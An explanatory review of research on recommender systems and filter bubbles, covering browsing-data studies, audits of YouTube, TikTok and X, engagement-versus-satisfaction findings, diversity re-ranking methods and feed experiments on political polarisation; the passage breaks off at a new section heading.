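*Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) used the browsing records of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. Unlike Facebook's records, these include what people read on other sites. News that people reached through social networks and search engines differed more from person to person than news they reached by going directly to a news site, but it also included more from the political side each person liked less.

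An invented example shows how both findings can be true. One reader goes directly to a mildly left-wing site (−0.2) and another to a mildly right-wing one (0.2). Their averages are 0.4 apart, and neither sees the other side. On a social network, the first reader gets three articles at −0.6 and one at 0.6, and the second gets the reverse. Their averages are now −0.3 and 0.3, so the gap has grown to 0.6, but a quarter of what each reads comes from the other side.

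People in the study did most of their reading by going directly to the home pages of their favourite, mostly mainstream outlets, so social media and search had limited influence overall. In their own browsing data from 2019, Braghieri and colleagues found that visits that began on social media were only slightly more polarised than those that began on a news site's home page. People who went directly to news sites divided almost entirely by choosing different outlets, while people who came from social media also read different articles from the same outlets.

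Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, take web-tracking evidence of this kind as a sign that filter bubbles are primarily about what people are exposed to and not merely what they prefer. That seems too strong, because a browsing record can show that someone arrived from Facebook but not whether the ranking, a friend or the reader's own habits put the link in front of them.

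In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news...* (2023), a study of Google Search, Robertson and colleagues compared what people saw with what they chose. Around the American elections of 2018 and 2020, volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the results Google showed them, the links they followed and the other sites they visited. The news they engaged with was more partisan, in the direction of their own party, than the news in their search results. Google's results therefore don't explain the one-sidedness of what people read. However, those results depend on what people type, and somebody who searches for "election fraud proof" has already narrowed what Google will show them.

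The wording of questions may matter even more with AI chatbots, which give one composed answer instead of a page of competing links. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) ran two experiments on how people research controversial subjects. People who used a conversational system built on a language model asked more one-sided questions than those who used ordinary web search. The bias was stronger when the researchers gave the system opinions that matched the user's own. This is decent evidence that conversational search can encourage selective exposure, at least within a single session. The experiments didn't test how months of use affect a person's range of sources, and the system was much weaker than current chatbots, which may search and answer quite differently.

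### Test accounts that imitate real viewers

Studies of YouTube long seemed to conflict. Bots that chose videos by fixed rules received ideologically biased recommendations, while real people's viewing records showed no increase in radical videos over time. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that neither kind of study can identify the cause. A bot that clicks on every recommendation may watch partisan videos, but a real person with the same history might have found even more partisan ones without recommendations.

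They solved this by giving several bots the same viewing history. They selected 125 people from a large panel of Americans, using viewing records from October 2021 to December 2022. For each person, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top suggestion beside the current video, another picked at random from those suggestions, and the third picked at random from the home page.

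The bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and large for heavy viewers of far-right channels. Home-page suggestions were the most moderate. The difference between the bots did not grow or shrink over the 60 videos, though one might expect it to if YouTube were gradually leading people to more extreme videos.

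In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news. Far-right suggestions beside the videos almost disappeared within about 30 videos of the switch, whether the bot had previously watched 30 videos or 120. They lasted longer on the home page, especially for bots that had watched 120.

This experiment gives much better evidence about cause than earlier audits did. It shows that someone who followed only recommendations would have watched more moderate videos than someone who also used searches, subscriptions and links from elsewhere. This is not quite a comparison of YouTube with and without recommendations, because the real people also saw recommendations and must have clicked on some of them. The experiment also measures the average political position of the videos, not their range, so a viewer who went from far-right channels to a single centrist channel would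 count as more moderate even if they saw less variety than before.

The results apply to YouTube after it made substantial changes to its recommendations in 2019, so they do not show whether the stories of radicalisation from before then were true.

### TikTok and X

TikTok plays a video as soon as it loads, so its software has more control over what people see than software on a site where they pick from a list. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) describes 323 experiments with test accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. The researchers had each account watch selected partisan videos, then recorded TikTok's recommendations, about 394,000 videos in all. Accounts that began with Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than accounts that began with Democratic ones. The Democratic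 accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing party than the Republican accounts did.

On these figures, the same feed was politically narrower for one side than for the other, which an average over all the accounts would have hidden. The figures don't establish whether TikTok favoured Republicans deliberately, because a system that promotes whatever holds people's attention could produce the same imbalance if one party's videos held it better.

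Audit results also depend on what the test accounts do. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), test accounts passively watched large numbers of left-wing or right-wing election videos, but TikTok's recommendations did not become meaningfully political. An auditor who stopped there might have reported that TikTok has no political filter bubble, even though the accounts had not shown enough interest in politics to test for one.

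The same paper cites work by Vombatkere and colleagues, who examined the records of real TikTok users and found that roughly 30–50% of the videos in a feed reinforced interests the system had already detected. The rest introduced other subjects, but these may have nothing to do with politics, such as cooking, so a varied feed can still contain no opposing political views.

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) tracked 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts hour by hour, on three contested topics, and found no evidence that TikTok suppressed either side's reach by a moderate or large amount. This is reassuring about censorship, but we can learn very little about filter bubbles from reach alone, because two videos on opposite sides could each reach a million people without a single viewer in common.

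*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reviews several audits of Twitter and its successor X. In 2021, Bandy and Diakopoulos used test accounts modelled on users from different communities, and found that Twitter's algorithmic feed showed them more niche partisan accounts and fewer bipartisan sources. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 election, and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most when the site showed people posts by accounts they don't follow. These results are hard to read as a trend because the company changed owners, staff and software between the two studies.

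### A newspaper's front page

One of the most detailed experiments by a news publisher comes from Aftenposten, a Norwegian newspaper. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on about 58,000 subscribers that ran for 34 days from the end of November 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Schibsted, which owns Aftenposten.

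Everyone in the test used the newspaper's mobile app. Editors chose the pool of eligible articles and placed the top four by hand, along with a few others further down. Software ordered most of the rest. For half of the subscribers, it ranked articles by popularity, freshness and past performance on the front page. For the other half, a personal score made up 20% of the ranking. The score came from a matrix factorisation model, which the newspaper retrained every three hours on the previous three weeks of clicks.

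| | Same ranking for everyone | 20% personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of articles shown, by section | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Gini coefficient of clicks, by section | 0.552 | 0.542 |
| Different articles shown per day, across the group | 142 | 245 |
| Share of clicks that went to popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Clicks per person over the test | 11.8 | 11.9 |

Holzleitner and colleagues found that personalisation spread the articles shown more evenly across sections such as world news, culture and sport, and spread clicks slightly more evenly too. Readers also scrolled past about 12% fewer articles to find the ones they clicked. The researchers conclude that a small amount of personalisation made reading more diverse, and they expect it to make readers better informed in the long run.

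The first claim is true only of the group, and the second doesn't follow. When the four listeners in the earlier example gave up reggae, their total listening became less concentrated even though each person's range halved. The table doesn't rule out a mild version of this at Aftenposten. The rise from 142 to 245 articles has a similar weakness, because people who see different front pages will together see more articles even if no individual does.

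The result depends on the baseline, as it does for shops and streaming services. Aftenposten's old ranking gave half of its weight to popularity, so almost any other factor would have spread clicks more widely. A newspaper whose editors arranged the whole page by hand might get a different result.

Older tests reviewed by Holzleitner and colleagues show that what readers see depends heavily on a recommender's design. Google News once used a form of collaborative filtering that often recommended entertainment news to people who never read it, because so many others did. This widened the range of news they were shown, though they hadn't asked for it. When Google improved the system in 2010, clicks on recommended stories rose by 30% but total clicks on the home page did not, so the recommendations apparently drew clicks away from other parts of the page. In a ten-day test in 2019, a Dutch financial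 newspaper gave more weight to recent articles, and its recommendations became more varied without becoming less accurate.

### Topic variety and political variety

Even a count of sections for each individual reader would not have told Aftenposten whether people were meeting opposing views. Sections are topics, and a reader can cover many topics from one political position, or one topic from every position. Entropy shows the difference for two invented readers:

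| What the person reads | Entropy over topics | Entropy over political sides |
|---|---|---|
| Four left-wing articles, on tax, health, climate and immigration | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Four articles on immigration, two left-wing and two right-wing | 0 bits | 1 bit |

*How should we measure filter bubbles?* found that the range of topics narrowed slightly after people signed up to two news sites, but found no evidence that political variety fell. A study that measured only topics would therefore reach a different conclusion from one that measured only politics. One possible explanation is that a system that learns from clicks can quickly detect that someone never opens the sports pages, but may learn much less about their politics, particularly if the site publishes only a narrow range of opinion. Ranking also cannot add viewpoints that the site doesn't publish.

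Political variety also doesn't measure how much news people see. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares reactions to news posts with reactions to posts by shops, sports leagues and entertainment companies over the same period, and attributes a fall in the visibility of news to changes in the feed. Suppose Ana used to see ten left-wing and ten right-wing articles a week and now sees one of each. She still hears from both sides equally, so Pariser's worry about people hearing only their own side doesn't apply to her. But his other worry does, that software would push down news about important public matters.

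Researchers have to decide what makes an article left-wing or right-wing. Bakshy and colleagues classified articles by who shares them, and Braghieri and colleagues by their content. If two outlets with politically opposed audiences publish the same news agency report word for word, the first method can put the copies on opposite sides, while the second gives them the same score. A study that uses the first method may therefore place two readers in separate bubbles even though they read the same article.

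## Whether approval shows that people are well served

Suppose a fair comparison shows that a recommender has narrowed somebody's listening to jazz. If jazz is what she wants, it may have done her no harm. The case for leaving her alone rests on three premises:

1. People click on and like the things that satisfy them.
2. People who are satisfied with what they see are not missing anything they would like better.
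3. People who are satisfied now will go on being satisfied.

If all of these hold, a service with plenty of clicks and likes is serving its users well, even if its recommendations are narrow. The argument covers only the users' own interests. A feed that someone enjoys can still make them a worse voter, which affects other people.

### Clicks and stated wishes

Economists call the wants people show in their behaviour *revealed preferences*, and the wants they report *stated preferences*. They usually trust revealed preferences more, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. But if clicks reflect satisfaction, the two should mostly agree.

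Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replying or lingering. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the top ten tweets from this ranking and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users judged all the tweets in random order, answering questions such as whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

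| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expresses | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones. But they preferred the chronological political tweets to the ranked ones, which also made them feel worse about the other party. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so a company that judged its ranking by time spent would not have noticed that users preferred the chronological political tweets.

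The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and each survey covered only one point in time. The results are still good evidence that engagement and satisfaction can differ, at least in politics. They are much weaker evidence about songs and films, which seldom provoke arguments.

Milli and colleagues tested a feed based on what people said they wanted, re-ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. However, the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed was therefore more pleasant to read but probably narrower politically.

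The pool held only 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have included few civil tweets from the other side. The researchers also tried a version that favoured less hostile tweets whenever a person had rated several equally. This version greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

Some kinds of engagement seem to be better signs of approval than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts by accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted.

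People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies showed almost no such relationship (0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats), presumably because people often reply to disagree. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts of the kind that annoyed them.

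Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly, and their figures for personal engagement come from only 961 reactions by 149 people. The mismatch between values and ranking was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the ranking slightly matched Republicans' values. Engagement may therefore be a tolerable guide to what one group values but a bad guide for another group on the same site.

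Viewing time is similarly ambiguous. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that people may finish a video because they enjoy it, are frightened by it or want to check whether it is true. He imagines somebody who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps recommending material about the illness.

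### What people never see

Ana can say whether she enjoyed last night's thriller, but not whether she would have preferred a documentary she has never heard of. People can therefore approve of most of their recommendations even when the system has low recall, meaning that it misses much of what they would like. They may still sense that something is missing.

Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, interviewed 12 young people who used the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu or Douyin every day. All of them found their feeds repetitive, and nine wanted something different but could not say what. One said, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of". The most common response, which eight mentioned, was to keep scrolling in the hope of finding something better. The interviews show how a service that counts scrolling as engagement could record boredom as approval, though 12 people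 are far too few to show how common this is.

People can judge what they are missing by looking at somebody else's recommendations. *OtherTube* (2022) describes a system that showed users strangers' YouTube recommendations. Some users developed new interests or rediscovered old ones, and others did not. This is roughly what one would expect if some people's feeds leave out things they would like, while others' already suit them.

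Lee and Johar (2026), in *The Effect of Personalized Content in Media Entertainment on Engagement*, report eleven experiments on how personalised songs and videos affect people's wish to discuss music or short videos in general. People who did not identify strongly with the subject enjoyed it more and became keener to talk about it. Those who did became less keen, apparently because they felt less confident about their knowledge. A devoted music fan could therefore love every song on a personalised playlist and still feel less able to talk about music.

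*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides much larger evidence of hidden tastes. It studied a short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

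According to Luo and colleagues, the system had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so they had few chances to click on one, and the estimate stayed low. When people responded to the campaign's reminders, the system learned from their responses and kept recommending related videos after the reminders stopped. The random assignment gives good evidence that the campaign increased use. The explanation for this increase is less certain because it relies on patterns in the platform's logs, but it is consistent with the effect outlasting the campaign.

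The experiment did not test whether more varied recommendations are good for people, but in it, people's earlier clicks were a poor guide to what they would have enjoyed. This counts against the premise that satisfied users are missing nothing. Once the system had found a genuine taste, it also used that taste to keep people watching in the middle of the night. By the usual measures the platform was now serving them better. Some of them may have regretted staying up, but the study measured only how long they used the app and did not track sleep or regret.

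### Tastes that change with exposure

Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, noticed that Spotify kept recommending songs he loved until he could not stand them. He built a mathematical model of this effect, which the *Journal of Cultural Economics* published in 2026. Knight explains the model's main idea in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*: people need some exposure to a style before they appreciate it, but too much makes them tired of it.

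An invented formula with this shape shows what can go wrong:

$$u=\frac{q\,F\,(10-F)}{25}$$

Here $u$ is how much a listener enjoys a style, $q$ is its quality and $F$ is how familiar it is, from 0 to 10. Enjoyment is highest when $F = 5$, where it equals $q$.

| | Quality | Familiarity | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco at the start | 7 | 5 | 7.0 |
| Disco after months of heavy play | 7 | 8 | 4.5 |
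| Hip-hop when it is new to the listener | 10 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Hip-hop once the listener knows it | 10 | 5 | 10.0 |

A service that always plays what the listener will enjoy most that day starts with disco. After months of disco, it still plays disco, which now scores 4.5 against 3.6 for the alternative. Its predictions are right every time, but the listener's enjoyment has dropped by more than a third, and the service never plays a style that would eventually have scored 10.

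The service in this example is short-sighted, but it could have full information about the curve. Knight argues that real services behave like this because they test changes over weeks or months, while tastes develop over years. He also models a service that does not account for the curve and treats enjoyment as a direct measure of quality. It would rate hip-hop 3.6 and drop it, and so would never collect the evidence that the rating was wrong. Such a system eventually stops recommending anything unfamiliar, as Dolan reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (2026). It can also get stuck alternating between a good item that it has overplayed and a poor one, because it does not account for the fact that a rest would make the good one enjoyable again.

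In Knight's simulations, listeners were better off in the long run when the service made a moderate number of mistakes. The mistakes gave them a break from overplayed favourites and time to start liking unfamiliar styles. Too many mistakes made listeners worse off.

Jiang and colleagues found almost the opposite in their simulation of self-reinforcing interests, where a little noise sped up the narrowing. The two results are compatible because interest could keep growing in that simulation, whereas in Knight's model it always fades with too much exposure, which noise interrupts. The case for random suggestions therefore depends on whether people tire of what they are shown.

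Knight's model contains no data about real listeners. The inverted U is plausible for songs, and Knight cites psychological research to support it, but the harm a service can do depends on how quickly enjoyment rises and falls. In the model, the service also controls everything people hear, whereas today's listeners still hear music elsewhere, such as at parties. Knight suggests that an algorithm in charge of all music discovery in 1978 would have buried hip-hop, which spread through parties in the Bronx.

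The Netflix experiment, in which people watched slightly more with a newer recommender, does not refute the model, because it lasted only 60 days. Knight argues that recommenders look good in tests this short even as people's tastes wear out. A fair test would follow people for years, giving some highly personalised recommendations and others a more random or human-curated selection. No such test seems to exist, so the premise that satisfaction lasts has been neither proved nor disproved.

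### Re-ranking for variety

A service that wants to widen its recommendations need not rely on mistakes. A common method is *maximal marginal relevance*, which builds a list one item at a time and marks down items that resemble those already on it. At each step it adds the item $i$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{rel}(i)-(1-\lambda)\max_{j\in S}\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

where $\mathrm{rel}(i)$ is how well the item suits the user, $S$ is the list so far and $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ is how similar two items are. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts against variety.

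Suppose the system has two thrillers and a documentary for Ana, with relevance scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.6. The thrillers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the documentary, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. The list is empty at first, so nothing gets marked down and the better thriller goes on top. For second place, the scores are:

| | Relevance part | Penalty for similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
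| Second thriller | 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.325 |
| Documentary | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.39 |

The documentary comes second and the other thriller third. With $\lambda$ above about 0.76, the thrillers would take the first two places. If the home screen has room for only two films, this setting determines whether Ana sees the documentary there.

The method cannot correct a mistaken estimate of Ana's tastes. If the system had wrongly put the documentary's relevance at 0.4, the documentary would score 0.25 and the second thriller would score higher. The method also cannot add items that earlier stages have removed. Large services cut millions of items down to thousands, then hundreds, then tens, and by the last stage the remaining items may all be thrillers.

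### What happened when services added variety

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, tried several ways of adding variety on a short-video platform with over 100 million daily users. They rejected maximal marginal relevance as too limited. The experiments involved more than ten million people and lasted 3 to 13 days. The table compares the normal system with three of the methods they tried, each applied at the stage that ranks hundreds of candidate videos.

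| Method | Repetition among consecutive videos | Range of categories shown | Likes | Comments | Time per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes promoting new categories and demoting heavily watched ones | −1.61% | +0.77% | −0.01% | +0.17% | −0.02% |
| Comparing each video's score with the average response to its category | −3.34% | +3.36% | +0.42% | −0.43% | +0.14% |
| Choosing videos that differ from their neighbours in the feed | −4.65% | −0.18% | +0.73% | −0.82% | +0.02% |

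The method in the last row reduced repetition the most but slightly narrowed the range of categories people saw over the whole test. It probably spread out the familiar categories instead of adding new ones. A viewer might find such a feed pleasantly mixed without noticing that it includes no more categories than before.

The method in the middle row widened the range most. It ranks a video higher if the user seems to like it much more than people usually like that kind of video, so videos from popular categories no longer automatically rank highest. It also led users to spend slightly more time on the platform but post fewer comments. In the platform's ordinary records, people tended to respond badly when ten videos in a row came from only one or two categories, and sometimes when variety was very high.

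Other services have had similar results. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a live experiment that varied recommendations according to what a user might want at that moment, such as something familiar or something new. Users engaged with more novel content and a wider set of topics. In 2026 Spotify reported that a new podcast recommender had increased the discovery of new shows by up to 14.3% in tests, according to Salvador's *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (2026). Personalisation therefore does not necessarily have the same effect in every system as in the podcast experiment by Holtz and colleagues, where it increased listening but made it less varied.

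In these tests, adding some variety reduced engagement little or not at all. That should reassure companies, but it does not show that users are better off. The researchers mostly judged success by likes, comments and viewing time, the same measures that did not reveal users' dislike of the political posts Twitter selected for them. Tests of under two weeks are also too short to show whether anyone develops a lasting taste for something new.

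### Letting users decide

If clicks are unreliable and engineers should not guess, people could set the range of their recommendations themselves. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* with 102 Americans recruited in late 2021. Everyone used a news recommender with articles on 11 political topics and could vote each article up or down. Half could also see what the system had inferred about their interests and politics, and change it with sliders.

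The sliders made people more aware of how one-sided their recommendations were. With sliders, people who began with very partisan articles were more likely to move towards the centre, and those who began with moderate articles were somewhat more likely to move towards the extremes. Liu and colleagues suggest that people have a preferred level of partisanship and use the controls to reach it.

In both groups, people steered the system towards less political variety. Moving to the centre can by itself reduce variety. For example, a reader who switches from articles at −2, −1, 0 and 1 on a left-to-right scale to four articles at 0 has a selection that is both less extreme and less varied. Among people who began with moderately varied articles, those with sliders lost less variety. With only 51 people in each group, the study gives only rough estimates of these effects, but it does not support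 the hope that people will use control to get more politically varied articles.

User control seems more promising outside politics, when the system makes it easy. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) reports an experiment on a film website in which people with narrow habits clicked on a wider range of films after using a new interface for exploring. Xie and Qi built a program that describes the user's feed, offers a few directions to click on and then gradually mixes in new posts. In a laboratory study with 28 people, users explored 7.4 categories on average with it, compared with 4.1 when they had to start a conversation with a chatbot themselves. Both researchers work for Xiaohongshu, and a laboratory session is weak evidence of what people would do after a month.

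Large companies have begun to offer controls of this kind. Trattner describes those that Meta announced for Facebook on October 13, 2026, which let people state their interests in their own words. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session, but it combines these instructions with the signals it already uses. Instagram lets people adjust topics or reset their recommendations. TikTok also has topic controls but says they do not remove a subject completely.

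Trattner worries most about instructions that conflict with a person's later behaviour. Somebody who asks for no more disaster videos may still watch one that appears. If the system treats the request as one signal among many, the videos may gradually come back. He would require systems to honour an explicit request for a stated time, and auditors to check whether they do.

In the European Union, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. People can therefore opt out of personalised selection, but the law does not require the alternative to be varied. It might be a chronological feed or a list of popular items that is the same for everyone, so a person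 who switches off profiling may see less variety than before.

There is little evidence on how many people use such controls, and people who never open the settings get the default. Milli and colleagues note that services collect far fewer survey answers and control settings than clicks, and cite research in which users struggled to get what they wanted even with controls. Only three of Xie and Qi's 12 interviewees used the "not interested" button, and one complained that it brought more of the same category. The Facebook controls are less than two months old, so their long-term effect is unknown. Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* (2026) reports that researchers at Princeton are also studying the subject.

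### Whether imposed variety is paternalistic

Somebody has to choose that default. If a service gives the jazz lover opera because its engineers think opera would do her good, she can fairly object that she is an adult and did not ask for it. The objection is stronger in politics, where a company would have to decide which views a person should hear.

The usual reply is that a service can't avoid choosing for its users. *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (2022) calls curation a "historical constant", since people have always found culture through somebody's selection, such as a radio station's or a bookshop's. Today's selection doesn't simply follow users' wishes either, because streaming services design their recommenders for engagement, retention and revenue, as *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* points out.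 Setting $\lambda$ to 1 in the re-ranking formula removes the preference for variety, but this is as much a choice as setting it to 0.7.

This reply refutes the idea that ranking by predicted clicks doesn't influence people, but it doesn't justify any particular kind of variety. A bookshop has to put something in its window, but customers can still complain if it displays only what the owner thinks they should read.

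Whether the objection succeeds depends on why the service adds variety. Tech Policy Press' *What is media diversity and do recommender systems have it* lists several reasons that companies give. Spotify wants to help listeners discover new content, and TikTok wants to allow for preferences that people have not expressed. If this works, users get more of what they want by their own standards, so there is little to object to. TikTok also avoids showing clusters of videos about extreme dieting or sadness. This is paternalistic, but many people would accept it, particularly for teenagers. Spotify also aims to spread listening across less popular artists, which is not paternalistic because it is mainly for the artists' benefit. The jazz lover could reasonably object if this made her evening's listening worse.

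A visible setting for variety would meet much of the objection, since anyone who dislikes the default could change it. The service would still need a way to choose that default. Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of the change helps less than it seems to, because exposure can create the taste they report. If the jazz lover hears opera for a year and comes to love it, she will probably approve of what the service did, but she might have been just as content with a year of folk music or another year of jazz.

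## From narrower exposure to social harm

A listener whose recommendations narrow to jazz bears any loss herself. Pariser and Sunstein worried more about losses that fall on everybody, such as a public that cannot agree on basic facts or whose members despise each other. Their argument has three premises:

1. Recommender systems narrow what people see.
2. Narrower exposure changes people's beliefs, their feelings about others or what they know in common.
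3. These changes damage public life.

Whether recommender systems narrow what people see depends on the system, the baseline and the measure. Even where they do, the argument that this harms society requires that it also change people's minds in harmful ways. Researchers have mostly tested this in politics, by altering people's feeds and then asking about their views. A common measure is *affective polarisation*, how much more people dislike the other party than their own.

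### Changing the political balance of a feed

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the most direct tests. It involved 23,377 American Facebook users and ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, which included the presidential election. For about half of them, Facebook pushed down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, including posts unrelated to politics.

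| Share of what people saw | Ordinary feed | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources from the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Sources in between | 25.6% | 35.9% |

In surveys after the election, the two groups did not measurably differ on any of eight outcomes, which included affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the data ruled out effects of 0.12 or more on any of the eight outcomes. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The remaining estimate, 0.056, was for votes and opinions of candidates. If anything, people who saw fewer like-minded posts were slightly more partisan on this measure. Nyhan and colleagues also tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with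 extreme views, and found none statistically significant.

They suggest several reasons. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what a typical user saw on Facebook, and news 6.7%. Facebook is also one of many places where people hear about politics, and minds are hard to change during a bitter election. Participants also clicked on or reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw.

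For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, so the experiment tested a remedy more directly than the harm. Removing some like-minded posts may have no effect on a person's settled views, even if years of seeing such posts helped form those views.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave people chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the same election. People spent much less time on both platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, affective polarisation and distance from each other on issues did not change significantly.

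The experiment behind this result barely changed how one-sided people's feeds were, though the result is often cited against filter bubbles. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the chronological Facebook feed lowered the share of like-minded content from 53.7% to 48.1% and the share of opposing content from 20.7% to 18.7%. With either feed, people saw about 2.6 like-minded posts for every opposing one. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment lowered that ratio from 2.6 to 1.3, so their experiment is a much better test of whether one-sidedness matters.

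The chronological experiment was also disputed. Around the election, Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its ranking, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the ranked feed used as a baseline. According to Courthouse News, *Science* published the objection with an editorial and a response from the original researchers. The project's independent observer told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

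Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Facebook, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency changes caused that entire fall, and it applied throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed would still have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The calculation is rough, partly because the two papers define untrustworthy content differently, but it suggests the changes could explain about half of the difference.

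The objection is weaker against the findings on attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw, and they say only that other results might also change if those outcomes are related to misinformation. If Facebook's usual ranking was worse than the emergency version, the experiment could have understated the usual ranking's effects. But *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes a field experiment during the same election that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources in people's feeds by about 70%, with no measurable effect on numerous outcomes. Somewhat more or less misinformation therefore probably wouldn't have changed the result, at least within a few months. The emergency changes are also less of a problem for Nyhan and colleagues, because both of their groups had ranked feeds and should have received the changes.

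In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made recommendations more one-sided. They built a YouTube-like website with real YouTube videos and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of these, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

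Slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their policy views. Compared with balanced recommendations, they lowered the share of liberal videos chosen by 12 percentage points among conservatives and raised it by 6 points among liberals. On a scale of policy views from 0 to 1, the only clear effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who began with a conservative video, both in the same study of the minimum wage.

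However, someone who makes four choices and shifts by 6 to 12 percentage points watches, on average, only a quarter to half of a video more from one side. That is unlikely to change many minds. The fourth experiment was a stronger test because it gave people no choice of videos. Moderates who watched liberal videos about the minimum wage ended up with more liberal views than those who watched conservative ones, so the videos could change people's views. Sequences that became steadily more extreme had no more effect than sequences that did not.

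Liu and colleagues' results count against the idea that a slanted recommender quickly radicalises ordinary viewers. The researchers do not claim to have ruled out effects from months of viewing, or effects on a small number of susceptible people.

### Changing what the posts contain

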